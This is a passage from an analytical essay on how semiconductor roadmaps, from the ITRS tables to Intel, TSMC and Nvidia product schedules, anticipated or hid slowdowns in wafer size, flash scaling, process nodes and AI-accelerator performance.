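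Toolmakers stood to lose the revenue that chip makers would save. A factory using the larger wafers needs only 44% as many to make the same number of chips. If each new machine handles as many wafers per hour as the old one and costs 1.3 times as much, the toolmaker's revenue falls by 42%, the same share that the chip maker saves. Demand for chips would have to grow by 73% just to restore that revenue, before the toolmaker recovered any of its development costs.

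### From the 2001 date to the cancellation

In 2001 the ITRS committee projected high-volume production on 450 mm wafers for around 2013, twelve years after the move to 300 mm. It also warned that it was "far from clear" whether the usual method, pulling a single crystal out of molten silicon, could produce affordable wafers of that size. The 2003 tables list 300 mm for 2010 and 450 mm for 2012, with no column for 2011. The date had moved a year earlier, if at all, and no footnote or colour distinguishes the wafer row from the rows around it as a decision that companies had yet to make.

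In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for a 450 mm pilot line in 2012. The 2009 ITRS lithography chapter lists 450 mm equipment among the near-term challenges. In 2011 the ITRS group said the transition was scheduled for 2012 to 2018, but that suppliers' return on investment was "an issue". By then TSMC was delaying its own plans, and in 2012 it spoke of volume production in 2018.

The 2013 edition's table of lithography challenges no longer mentions 450 mm wafers. ASML paused its work on them that year, saying it would wait until customers' demand and timing were clear. The chip makers' joint development programme in Albany, New York, wound down by early 2017. Leading factories still use 300 mm wafers.

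Physical limits do not seem to have ended the 450 mm plan. Silicon suppliers grew the crystals and delivered test wafers, and toolmakers built machines to process them. The programme stopped before anyone had to show that the wafers would be affordable in large numbers, so the doubt of 2001 was never fully settled.

The toolmakers' returns, which depended on demand, are a better explanation. Few companies could fill a 450 mm factory, and Intel, the most eager to build one, sold mainly to a personal-computer market that shrank by about 10% in 2013. In January 2014 Intel left a nearly finished factory in Arizona idle. Competition also discouraged TSMC, whose former research head, Chiang Shang-yi, later recalled that the company came to see the larger wafer as a disadvantage. On 300 mm wafers it could outspend smaller foundries, while 450 mm would have drawn it into a spending race with Intel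 and Samsung.

The roadmap partly anticipated the 450 mm stall in its text but missed it in its tables. The 2001 edition pointed to the crystal, which was not what stopped the programme. The 2011 edition pointed to the right problem about two years before ASML paused, but only in a single sentence, beside a schedule that showed the transition as settled. Wafer diameter has not grown since, so this counts as a stall.

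### How flat flash cells ran out of room

Flash memory stores data as electrons trapped in each cell. A smaller cell holds fewer electrons, so losing a few can change the stored value. Cells closer together also disturb each other more. Flash nevertheless had the finest lines of any product and was the first to need quadruple patterning.

The next table gives the forecast half-pitch of flat flash memory, in nanometres.

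| Year | 2009 edition | 2013 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 23 | 18 |
| 2015 | 18 | 15 |
| 2018 | 13 | 12 |
| 2020 | 10 | 12 |
| 2022 | 8 | 12 |

In 2009 the ITRS projected that flat flash cells would shrink without a pause through the end of its table. By 2013 it expected the shrinking to stop at 12 nm in 2018. The industry reached 18 nm in 2013, two years earlier than projected in 2009, so watching for missed dates would not have given warning of the stall.

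Manufacturers stopped sooner than even the 2013 edition expected, at about 15 nm in the middle of the decade. Samsung had begun mass production of flash with 24 layers of cells in August 2013. In stacked flash, the cells surround a vertical channel that runs down through all the layers. If a cell of a given half-pitch takes up the same area as before, *n* layers have the same density as a single layer whose half-pitch is smaller by the square root of *n*:

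equivalent half-pitch = half-pitch / √*n*

With 24 layers, cells with a half-pitch of 39 nm match the density of the 8 nm cells that the 2009 table had planned for 2022. A half-pitch of 39 nm is close to what a single optical exposure can print. Real stacked cells are wider than this, and makers compensated with more layers. Flash memory, which had been driving the need for finer printing, no longer needed it or EUV.

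The 2011 edition mentions the change to memory with several layers of cells about two years before it happened, but in an easily missed place. The ITRS group had surveyed manufacturers about how many masks they would use, and noticed that the counts dropped in certain years. It suggested that one drop, in 2016, reflected this change. Samsung's first product came three years before that, so a toolmaker who planned around 2016 would have been late.

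Of these cases, flash comes closest to a stall that the roadmap anticipated and the industry escaped, but the lithography chapters only partly support that description. They included stacked cells two years before the cells went on sale in 2013, but gave too late a date for them. They did not show an end to the shrinking of flat cells until 2013. The industry had been working on stacking since at least 2007, when Toshiba published a stacked design.

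Flash customers buy bits, and bits per unit of area kept rising, so measuring layers instead of half-pitch did not hide a loss for them. But a chart of layer counts leaves out the change in a flash maker's costs, which occurred because each layer adds material to deposit and makes the channel deeper and harder to etch.

### Reading a one-for-one slip

If a planned date moves back by a year for every year that passes, the technology never arrives. For slower slips there is a simple correction. Let *R* be the number of years that a plan says are left, and *s* the number of years the date has moved per year so far. If the date keeps slipping at the same rate, the real wait is

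*R* / (1 − *s*)

In 2013 the ITRS group expected EUV in three years. Its forecast date had slipped by six years in the 12 years since 2001, so *s* was 0.5 and the corrected wait was six years. That gives 2019, the year EUV did arrive, but the match is partly luck because the result depends on which editions are used. The same calculation from the 2011 edition gives 2016. Using only the two latest editions makes *s* equal to 1, which implies that EUV would never arrive.

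The plan for 450 mm wafers slipped at a similar rate. The chip makers' 2008 agreement implied volume production in about 2014, assuming it would follow a pilot line by two years. By 2012 TSMC was giving 2018, so the date had slipped four years in four years. The correction again predicts that volume production would never arrive, and this time it was right. An outsider in 2013 could not have distinguished the two programmes by their recent records alone.

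Looking at investment would not have helped forecasters predict the stall in 450 mm wafers either. In 2012 Intel committed about €830 million to ASML's research, two-thirds of it for 450 mm.

The outcomes differed because each generation made without EUV needed more exposures, more masks and tighter alignment, so even a late and expensive EUV tool became a better purchase each year. Without 450 mm wafers, chipmakers could keep using 300 mm factories that already worked, and going without the larger wafers did not become harder as features shrank. The suppliers' incentives also differed. ASML could expect to sell expensive machines that nobody else made, while the makers of nearly every other tool in a 450 mm factory would have had to pay to develop new machines and then sell fewer of them.

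A one-for-one slip thus shows that a technology is no closer to being finished, but not whether anyone will keep paying for the work until it is. To judge that, an outsider would have to check whether the fallback is getting more expensive and who would profit from replacing it. In 2013 the lithography chapter had much of this information for EUV, in its counts of exposures for each kind of layer. For 450 mm, it had only one sentence, from 2011, about suppliers' returns.

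Slips are also of little use in judging a technology that is already in production and close to its limit. Flat flash cells stayed ahead of their roadmap dates until manufacturers abandoned them, and the stacked cells that replaced them arrived three years before the date in the 2011 chapter.

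## 2016–2024: company roadmaps replace the joint one

The ITRS published its 2015 edition in July 2016 and then closed. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) attributes the closure to changing research needs. An IEEE Spectrum article reposted in Climateer Investing's *Moore's Law* (2016) says the association also cited "waning industry participation". Semiconductor Digest's *New roadmap, new strategy* reports that the association had told participants there would be no more money for the work.

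Participation fell because few firms still made the most advanced chips. IEEE Spectrum's 2016 coverage counted 19 makers of leading-edge logic in 2001 and four in 2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. In the early 1990s, suppliers had struggled to find out what dozens of chip makers needed, and a shared schedule solved this. Four companies could tell suppliers their needs directly, and Fudzilla reports that they did so and did not want to reveal their plans to rivals. According to Semiconductor Digest, each had a secret internal roadmap.

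The companies that set the requirements for chips had also changed. A faster processor had once prompted the design of a new PC. *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020) reports that by the 2010s, the design of a new smartphone determined what its chips had to do. A phone maker planning a September launch needed a date from its own foundry, and an industry average was of little use.

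### Was the closing a sign of a stall?

The end of the roadmap does not necessarily mean that its contributors saw an end to progress, although the last edition forecast that gates would stop shrinking. Its chairman, Gargini, had also written with Conte in 2015 that heat had slowed progress in computing performance to a "snail's pace", according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

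But the number of leading-edge firms is a poor indicator of a stall. Fifteen firms dropped out in the fifteen years to 2016, while transistor density kept rising. They left because the cost of a new generation grew faster than their sales. Gargini told Communications of the ACM that only a company with revenue of perhaps $30 billion a year or more could afford to stay. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in August 2018, when TSMC was already producing 7 nm chips. GlobalFoundries had planned early production for that spring and had seemed committed until shortly before it withdrew.

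Willy Shih of Harvard Business School asked in the same article whether less competition would mean less progress. Gargini thought two suppliers were sufficient and three were "great". Neither view has much to do with physics. The closing of the joint roadmap showed that the industry had become concentrated, but anyone who took it in 2016 as a warning about transistor density would have been several years early. More directly, it removed the tables where outsiders could have looked for the next warning.

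### The IRDS without the leaders

The IRDS, the IEEE's successor to the ITRS, kept the fifteen-year horizon and much of the method. Its first white papers appeared in March 2017 (Merritt, 2017, *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*). The IRDS had a narrower base than the ITRS, which Korea and Taiwan had helped to sponsor. By 2023 its central committee had members only from Europe, Japan and the United States, according to the list in Gargini's editorial of that year, so Korea and Taiwan, home to Samsung and TSMC, had no seat. Individual engineers from both companies still contributed. Several were on the logic and memory team for the 2020 edition, which included nobody from Intel.

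The table compares forecasts from the 2016 and 2020 editions of IEEE's *More Moore* chapter. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate completely surrounds the channel.

| Forecast or target | 2016 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Move to gate-all-around begins | after 2019 | after 2022 |
| Shrinking of dimensions levels off | around 2024 | around 2028 |
| Smallest gate length | 12 nm | 12 nm |
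| Smallest gate pitch | 24 nm | 38 nm |
| Speed gain per generation | over 30% | over 15% |
| Energy saving per generation | over 50% | over 30% |
| Area saving per generation | over 50% | over 30% |
| Saving in cost per chip | 30–35% | 15% |

The 2016 forecast for gate-all-around transistors was three years too early. The 2020 forecast of 2022 was right for Samsung, which started production that year, but three years too early for TSMC and Intel, which followed in 2025. Under the ITRS's old two-company rule, the change to gate-all-around came in 2025. The 2020 chapter also accurately forecast that the older fin transistors would last until 2025.

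Over four years, the predicted end of shrinking moved four years later, just as the predicted end of optical printing had. The same revision raised the smallest expected gate pitch by more than half and roughly halved the gains expected from each generation. Progress was expected to last longer because it would be slower. Someone who compared only the end dates would have seen another false alarm and concluded that the outlook had improved.

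Gate pitch supports the more pessimistic reading. Intel's was 54 nm in the 10 nm generation of 2019 and 50 nm in the generation that went on sale in 2023, and it stayed at 50 nm after that. The 2016 forecast was therefore about right on when gate pitch would level off, at least at Intel, but it predicted a pitch less than half the actual size. The final ITRS had made the same kind of error about Intel's gate length. Other dimensions, such as the pitch of the finest wires, were still shrinking in 2024.

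The group had also lost track of what the leading chipmakers were producing. The 2020 edition, as Frazzoli quotes it, gives 36 nm as the smallest wire pitch in that year's logic chips, which it identifies as the "5 nm" generation. Analysts who examined TSMC's 5 nm chips put the figure at about 28 nm. The old committee had occasionally been wrong about current chips too, but on clock speeds and gate lengths, which anyone could check, whereas measuring a wire pitch that the maker keeps secret requires an electron microscope.

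### A clock forecast that agrees with itself

The 2020 chapter forecasts clock speeds of 3.1 GHz in 2020, 3.5 GHz in 2025 and 2.9 GHz in 2034. The decline comes from a steep rise in the resistance of the copper wires. As the wires get thinner, electrons scatter more often off their surfaces, and the lining that keeps the copper in place takes up more of the width. A faster transistor then adds little speed, because the signal spends most of its time in the wire.

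There is also a separate figure for heat. If designers keep power per unit of area constant, the average clock falls to 0.8 GHz by 2034. The ITRS's clock rows of 2003 and 2005 contradicted its power rows, so it is worth applying the same test here. The chapter has the area of a given circuit shrinking to 0.72 of its size with each generation and the energy of each switching event falling by 11%. At a constant clock, power per unit of area is then multiplied by

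0.89 / 0.72 ≈ 1.24

per generation. Over five or six generations this comes to a factor of 2.9 to 3.6. Starting from 3.1 GHz, designers would have to slow the average clock to between 0.9 and 1.1 GHz to compensate. That is close to the published 0.8 GHz, so the rows agree.

The chapter's near-term clock forecast, though consistent, was probably too low, after two decades of forecasts that were too high. It models a phone-sized chip of 80 mm² and forecasts clock speed growth of 2.5% a year. Apple's phone processors went from about 3.1 GHz in 2020 to a little over 4 GHz in 2024, or about 7% a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because phones reach their top speed in short bursts at a raised voltage, while the forecast is for the normal voltage.

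Predictions about the move to three dimensions are harder to score. Gargini guessed in Communications of the ACM that a leading firm would announce a 3D product in 2020 or 2021. He was right if stacking one finished chip on another counts, because AMD announced a processor with a memory chip stacked on top in 2021. If he meant transistors built in layers on the same piece of silicon, which would multiply density, he was too early. TOP500's *Next-Generation 3D Transistors Could Rejuvenate Moore's Law* had reported that the final ITRS gave no figures for cost or performance under 3D scaling, so no outcome could have contradicted that roadmap.

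### Intel's 10 nm process

After the joint roadmap ended, individual companies' dates were the ones that mattered, and these could slip too. Intel, for example, had led the industry for most of the roadmap's existence but was late with its 10 nm generation.

| When Intel gave the date | Volume production expected |
|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | 2016 |
| July 2015 | second half of 2017 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |
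| Outcome | 2019 for laptops, 2021 for servers |

In January 2018 Intel said it had met its goal of shipping 10 nm chips in 2017. James (2017) complained in *IEDM 2017*, an analyst's report from the December 2017 electron-devices conference, that there was still no Intel 10 nm chip on the market to take apart. The chip went on sale in May 2018, in small numbers and with its graphics section switched off. Intel's claim was true in a sense, but a buyer who wanted a hundred thousand processors had to wait until 2019.

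Intel aimed for 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm generation, rather than the usual doubling, without using EUV. The new techniques James lists include quadruple patterning, contacts placed directly over the working part of the gate, and cobalt in the finest wiring. Putting the contact over the gate saves space beside the transistor, but a small misalignment can connect the gate to its neighbour. Cobalt withstands high currents better than copper in very thin wires, but factories had little experience with it.

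Intel's management mainly blamed the patterning. Small losses compound when a chip needs many exposures. If each exposure left 99% of chips intact, about 90% would survive ten critical layers with one exposure each, but only about 60% would survive with five exposures per layer. Real defects are less regular than this, and Intel never published its yields (the share of chips that work), so outsiders cannot say how much each technique contributed. Bob Swan, who became chief executive in 2019, said Intel had set itself a more aggressive goal just as shrinking was getting harder.

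The date slipped from 2016 to 2019 over about three years, so the delay again grew by about a year for each year that passed. The process did arrive, as EUV had, and for a similar reason, because Intel could not remain a leading chip maker without it. Anyone who used Intel as a proxy for the industry would have diagnosed a stall in 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* noted that year that the remaining manufacturers' schedules were slipping, but also that phones with 7 nm chips were already available to customers.

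### Five nodes in four years

Intel's next process, then called 7 nm, was also delayed. In July 2020 the company said that the process's yields were a year behind target. A year later its new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, renamed the processes and promised a schedule that Intel later called "five nodes in four years".

| Process | Plan in July 2021 | First product on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | in production in 2021 | November 2021 |
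| Intel 4 | ready in late 2022, products in 2023 | December 2023 |
| Intel 3 | ready in the second half of 2023 | June 2024 |
| Intel 20A | production rising in 2024 | none |
| Intel 18A | early 2025 | January 2026 |

In 2022 Intel moved the target date for its 18A process up to the second half of 2024. In September 2024 it dropped plans to make its only announced 20A processor on that process, shifted production to an outside foundry and assigned its engineers to 18A.

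Whether Intel kept its promise depends on when a process counts as complete. Intel counted a process as complete when it was "manufacturing ready", meaning that engineers had finished development and a factory could begin production. Customers might get the first chip a year later. If only processes with products on sale count, Intel had completed three of the five by July 2025. By its own definition it claimed more, and it argued that the work on 20A had carried over into 18A. That argument is fair as engineering, since Intel first combined gate-all-around transistors with power delivered from the back of the chip in 20A, but nobody outside the company could buy 20A.

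The other definition is that of a node. Intel 7 was an improved version of the 10 nm process, with faster transistors and no gain in density. Intel advertised about twice the logic density for Intel 4, about 10% more for Intel 3, and about 30% more for 18A than for Intel 3. Multiplied together, these come to

2 × 1.1 × 1.3 ≈ 2.9

Five traditional generations would have multiplied density by 32. The plan would have increased density by about as much as one and a half traditional generations, which is slow for four years.

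The plan was still a real recovery and more than a relabelling exercise. Intel 4 arrived roughly on schedule, which no new Intel process had done in years, and 18A was less than two years behind its most ambitious date. But the slogan only counted process names and years, so customers could not tell from it how many transistors would fit on a chip or when.

### TSMC kept its dates

TSMC's record over the same years looks far better.

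| Generation | Date TSMC had given | Volume production | Years since previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | early 2018 | – |
| 5 nm | first half of 2020 | second quarter of 2020 | 2 |
| 3 nm | second half of 2022 | end of December 2022 | 2.7 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | end of 2025 | 3 |

TSMC held its ceremony for 3 nm volume production on 29 December 2022, two days before the deadline. The process brought in almost no revenue in the first half of 2023 and about 6% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, when Apple began selling a phone that used it. Most other customers waited for a second, less expensive version, which entered production at the end of 2023. Calling the 2022 milestone "volume production" was again generous, though the delay was months rather than years.

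The last column is more useful for spotting a stall. TSMC met every date in the table, but the interval between dates grew from two years to three. A company that sets its own schedule can meet its dates even as the trend slows, because it can allow for the slowdown when choosing them. A slowdown may therefore appear in a company's roadmap only as longer intervals between dates. In the ITRS it appeared as a missed target, because the ITRS had set its dates by extending the old trend.

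### The memory cell that stopped shrinking

Much of a processor is static random-access memory (SRAM), which holds the data the processor needs immediately, usually in cells of six transistors. Designers repeat the cell millions of times, so they pack it as tightly as the process allows. The cell's area is one of the few figures that companies still publish.

The next table sets TSMC's smallest cells beside the density gains it advertised over the previous generation. "Mixed" means a typical whole chip.

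| Generation | Cell area (µm²) | Advertised density gain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 0.027 | – |
| 5 nm | 0.021 | 1.8× logic |
| 3 nm, first version | 0.0199 | 1.7× logic |
| 3 nm, main version | 0.021 | 1.6× logic, 1.3× mixed |
| 2 nm | about 0.0175 | over 1.15× mixed |

The 2 nm figure comes from press reports and is less certain than the rest. TSMC itself gave a density of 38 megabits per square millimetre for complete blocks of memory. That is a gain of a little over 10%, which suggests that the practical improvement is smaller than the cell size implies.

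The SRAM cell shrank by about 12% a year from 7 nm to 5 nm. From 5 nm to 2 nm it shrank by about 3% a year, even on the more favourable figure, and for most of that time it did not shrink in the main process. In 2020 TSMC still projected that SRAM would be about 20% denser at 3 nm. The joint roadmap, the IRDS, did better. Its 2020 chapter lists the slower shrinking of memory cells as a challenge for 2020 to 2025 and attributes it to the slower shrinking of fin and gate pitch. TSMC published the 3 nm cell size in December 2022, so the roadmap's readers had about two years' notice, although the text of the warning gave no figure.

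A blended figure can rise through all this. TSMC's mixed chip is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits by area. If each part becomes denser by its own factor, the gain for the whole chip is

1 / (0.5/*g*<sub>logic</sub> + 0.3/*g*<sub>SRAM</sub> + 0.2/*g*<sub>analog</sub>)

If density increases by a factor of 1.6 for logic, 1.0 for SRAM and 1.1 for analog (a figure TSMC once gave for 3 nm), the density of the whole chip increases by a factor of 1.26, close to the advertised 1.3. The chip shrinks by a fifth, but its SRAM does not shrink. For a processor that is 60% SRAM, 30% logic and 10% analog, the same process increases density by a factor of only 1.14.

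The fixed recipe also hides how density gains shrink over several generations. After one such step, SRAM's share of the chip rises from 30% to 38%, because everything around it has shrunk. After a second identical step, the share reaches 45%, and the density gain falls from 1.26 times to 1.20. If the SRAM cell never shrinks again, the original design can become at most 3.3 times denser, however small the logic gets. A company that starts each comparison from a new chip with 30% SRAM will not show this decline.

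This counts as masking for readers of the headline figures, but it is a mild case, since TSMC stated how it calculated mixed density and published the cell size at a conference. Switching from logic to mixed density also made the advertised gains smaller and more realistic. However, comparing the 1.6 of one generation with the 1.15 of the next is misleading, because the first figure measures logic density and the second measures mixed density. On the mixed measure, the gains were 1.3 over about three and a half years and 1.15 over two, or 7–8% a year for each generation. The same calculation for the step from 7 nm to 5 nm, using TSMC's figure of 1.2 for analog, gives about 21% a year. The density of a typical chip from the industry's most punctual manufacturer was therefore growing at about a third of its earlier rate, and the slowdown did not show up as a missed date.

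AMD's stacked processor partly avoids the problem by keeping extra memory on a separate chip made with an older, cheaper process, since a newer process would hardly shrink the memory. Buyers get more memory, but they also pay for the second chip and for joining the two.

### Who reads a company roadmap

The ITRS was written for toolmakers and researchers, who needed to know what to build. A company roadmap has those readers too, but also investors, customers choosing a foundry, governments awarding subsidies and engineers deciding where to work. Most of them want reassurance as well as information.

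A missed date hurts a company much more than it hurt the ITRS, which lost only credibility. Intel's shares fell by about 16% the day after it announced the 7 nm delay in 2020. A company can also lose customers, some of them permanently.

American securities law limits the penalty for a missed forecast. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, they must prove that the speaker knew it was false. Plans and objectives for future operations count as forward-looking. The act does not require companies to update outdated forecasts. It does not protect statements about the present or stop the regulator from bringing a case. "We expect volume production in 2017" is therefore much safer than "we are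 in volume production", which may be one reason companies define terms such as "ready" and "shipping" so loosely.

Leaving something out carries even less legal risk. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates the main antifraud rule's ban on misleading statements only if it turns something the company did say into a half-truth. A manufacturer can drop gate length, yield or wafer cost from its slides without explanation. The joint roadmap's tables had rows for voltage, power, area and frequency, and checking them against each other exposed the problem with the clock forecast. Readers can't do the same with a slide that gives only a name, a year and a percentage.

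Companies can also set dates so vague that they are almost certain to meet them. In a December 2023 statement on its research, Intel said it expected back-side power, glass substrates and a new way of bonding chips to reach production "this decade".

### Does competition make the dates better?

There is a good argument that company roadmaps foresee stalls better than the joint one did. A company knows its own yields, which no committee saw. Its customers design products around its dates, often pay in advance, and can inspect test chips long before the public hears anything. Apple launches a phone every autumn, and a foundry that failed to deliver a process it had promised Apple would lose its largest account. The ITRS faced no such pressure. TSMC's record of meeting its dates fits this argument well.

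The argument against company roadmaps starts with Intel. A firm that has fallen behind gains the most from an ambitious schedule, because it needs customers and capital before it has anything to show them. It can defend the schedule for years because outsiders can't see the evidence. When the ITRS overreached, engineers from rival companies had at least taken part in the discussions. Competition also reduces how far ahead roadmaps are useful. TSMC's dates were reliable two or three years ahead, while in 2007 the joint roadmap predicted wire dimensions for 2016 and 2019 to within about an eighth.

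TSMC and Intel faced the same competition, so competition alone cannot explain why TSMC kept its dates and Intel did not. They also differed in who relied on those dates. TSMC made its promises to customers who would notice within weeks if chips failed to arrive. Intel in the 10 nm years was mostly promising processes to its own product divisions, which could not go elsewhere, and it could keep selling 14 nm chips in the meantime. This suggests that an outsider can judge a date by whether a named buyer has staked a product on it and could go elsewhere. Two companies are a small sample, though, and demand from Apple could not have made a physically impossible process work.

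## 2024–2026: roadmaps for AI chips, memory and fabs

Nvidia designs accelerators, the chips that train and run most large AI models. It owns no factories, so TSMC makes its silicon, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply its memory. Nvidia used to release a new design about every two years, but *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) presented a "one-year rhythm" with named products up to 2027.

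The table compares such promises with what customers received. AMD and Google, which design competing chips, are there for comparison.

| Product | Promised | First production shipments | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | same quarter, $11 billion |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | July 2025 | quarter to October 2025 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2026 | August 2026 | quarter to October 2026, nearly $20 billion |
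| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 | – | – |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | – | – |
| AMD MI325X | late 2024 | late 2024 | early 2025 |
| AMD MI350 | 2025 | mid-2025 | second half of 2025 |
| Google Ironwood | late 2025 | November 2025 | – |

Nvidia has met every date that has come due, to the year, but Blackwell was about six months late, a delay too short to show on a chart with one column per year. Chief executive Jensen Huang told investors in May 2024 that production shipments would start in the quarter ending in July. In August the company said it had changed one of the chip's masks to get more working chips from each wafer, and production shipments moved to the quarter ending in January 2025.

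Nvidia's statements about Vera Rubin, which pairs a Rubin accelerator with a Vera processor, show how loosely a supplier can use the word "production". Nvidia announced in January 2026 that Rubin was "in full production". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (2026) reports that the first samples shipped in late February. On 31 May, NVIDIA (2026) described the platform as "ramping into full production". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that the first revenue-earning racks shipped in August. The January statement may have been true of the chips, since it takes months to get from the start of a wafer to a finished rack, but a customer who took it to mean that racks were shipping would have been seven months early.

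Nvidia also calls Rubin the fastest product rollout in its history, but whether that is right depends on how the rollout is measured. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) puts the first quarter of production shipments at nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. That is more than Blackwell's $11 billion, but a smaller share of data-centre revenue, at about 18% against 31% for Blackwell in its first quarter. The rollout is smaller still when counted in machines. Tom's Hardware calculates that, at an estimated $5 million to $7.8 million a rack, $20 billion would buy about 2,550 to 3,975 racks, or hundreds of thousands of accelerators rather than millions.

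On 1 December 2026 Nvidia said it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). The estimate for the previous quarter implies about the same monthly average, so this figure alone does not show that the rollout was still accelerating.

### What changed behind the dates

A company can keep a release date by changing what it delivers. In June 2024 AMD promised its MI325X with 288 GB of memory, then released it on schedule with 256 GB. Nvidia filled its 2025 slot with Blackwell Ultra, a revision of Blackwell. According to Nvidia's published specifications, Blackwell Ultra is 1.5 times as fast as Blackwell in one kind of 4-bit arithmetic and has about 50% more memory, but is no faster at 8 or 16 bits. Someone who only counted releases would have seen the schedule continue and missed how little most of the arithmetic had changed.

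The specifications on a roadmap can also improve. In March 2025 Nvidia planned a memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes a second for each Rubin chip, and its later specification lists 22. Nvidia's 2024 chart showed Rubin Ultra with 12 stacks of memory, which would come to 432 GB at Rubin's 36 GB per stack. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Nvidia was showing a system with 1 TB. Rubin CPX, a companion chip for processing long prompts, was on the platform's parts list in February 2026, but Nvidia shelved it soon afterwards.

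Nvidia's roadmap is hard to follow because the meaning of its rack names has changed. In March 2025, "NVL144" meant a rack with 72 Rubin packages, because Nvidia was counting the two GPU dies in each package. In 2026 it went back to counting packages and renamed that rack NVL72. "NVL144" now means the Kyber rack planned for Rubin Ultra, which holds 144 packages.

The date for Nvidia's Kyber rack is the first on this roadmap to be seriously disputed. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the rack had slipped by more than 12 months, from 2027 to 2028. Huang had shown it on stage only three months before (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, attributes the delay to the midplane, a large circuit board that joins the parts of the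 rack, and adds that Nvidia dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

Nvidia replied that "our roadmap is intact" but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Both sides could be right. If Rubin Ultra chips go on sale in 2027 in the existing kind of rack, Nvidia will have kept the date for the chip, while customers wait another year for the system meant to link 144 of them. A useful roadmap entry would therefore specify the chip, the number of chips linked together and the memory, as well as the year.

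### H100 against B200

Official data sheets cover both the H100, from 2022, and the Blackwell B200, from 2024, so comparing the two is a good way to check what a headline gain consists of. Speed is measured in petaFLOPS, or thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second, and depends on the number format. The chips can do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and 4-bit numbers double the rate again, though each step down gives less precision.

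The advertised rate also depends on sparsity. If two of every four weights in a model are zero, the chip can skip them, which doubles the advertised rate. Most models do not have zeros in this pattern, so the "dense" rate, without sparsity, is the safer figure for most users. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet gives the chip's fastest rates with sparsity. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists both rates for the B200.

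| Comparison, in petaFLOPS | H100 | B200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest advertised rate (8-bit against 4-bit, sparse) | 3.96 | 18 | 4.5× |
| Same format (8-bit, sparse) | 3.96 | 9 | 2.3× |
| Same format, dense | 1.98 | 4.5 | 2.3× |
| Same format, dense, per die | 1.98 | 2.25 | 1.14× |
| Same format, dense, per kilowatt | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6× |

A die is a single piece of silicon. The H100 has one, with an area of 814 mm², and the B200 joins two of about that size in one package. Its power limit is 1,000 W instead of 700 W. The headline gain breaks down as

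4.5 ≈ 2 (smaller format) × 2 (second die) × 1.14 (faster die)

so a given area of silicon became only about 14% faster at the same work in roughly two years.

Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong state that each of the chip's processing blocks does twice as much 8-bit or 16-bit work per clock cycle as in the H100. The whole package is only 2.3 times as fast, which implies that the number of blocks multiplied by the clock speed rose by about 14%, even though the package has two dies. Each block had grown, so far fewer fit on a die.

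Sparsity makes no difference in this table because it doubles both sides, but it matters when a comparison mixes sparse and dense rates. Nvidia claims on its specification page that Rubin delivers up to ten times the throughput of the B200 in producing text, but according to a footnote, the test uses sparse arithmetic for Rubin and dense arithmetic for the B200. In March 2025 the company advertised a Rubin rack as 3.3 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack, using a rate of 50 petaFLOPS per chip that it now labels as sparse. The dense rate is 35 petaFLOPS, about 2.6 times that of Blackwell Ultra.

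Disclosure of the basic rates has improved. NVIDIA's (2024) data sheet for the B200 system gave only "72 petaFLOPS training and 144 petaFLOPS inference" (inference means running a finished model). The later version (NVIDIA, 2026) names the formats and gives two rates for each. These show that 72 petaFLOPS was the sparse 8-bit rate for eight chips, so a developer training an ordinary dense model in that format could get at most 36.

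### Did the headline hide a stall?

Two chips are too few to identify a stall, because a stall has to last. The next table extends the dense rates back to the A100 of 2020, using figures from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, and forward to Rubin, whose values are preliminary.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, petaFLOPS | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.25 | 4 |
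| 8-bit, petaFLOPS | – | 1.98 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| Large dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit per die | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 2 |
| Maximum power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | – |
| 64-bit, teraFLOPS | 19.5 | 67 | 37 | 33 |

Speed per die at 16 bits rose 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100, 1.14-fold from the H100 to the B200 and 1.8-fold from the B200 to Rubin. The small gain with the B200 was a pause rather than a stall, and it was not visible at all in the headline number. TSMC made the B200 with a process closely related to the H100's, so Nvidia had little new manufacturing technology to draw on. Faster growth resumed when Rubin moved to 3 nm.

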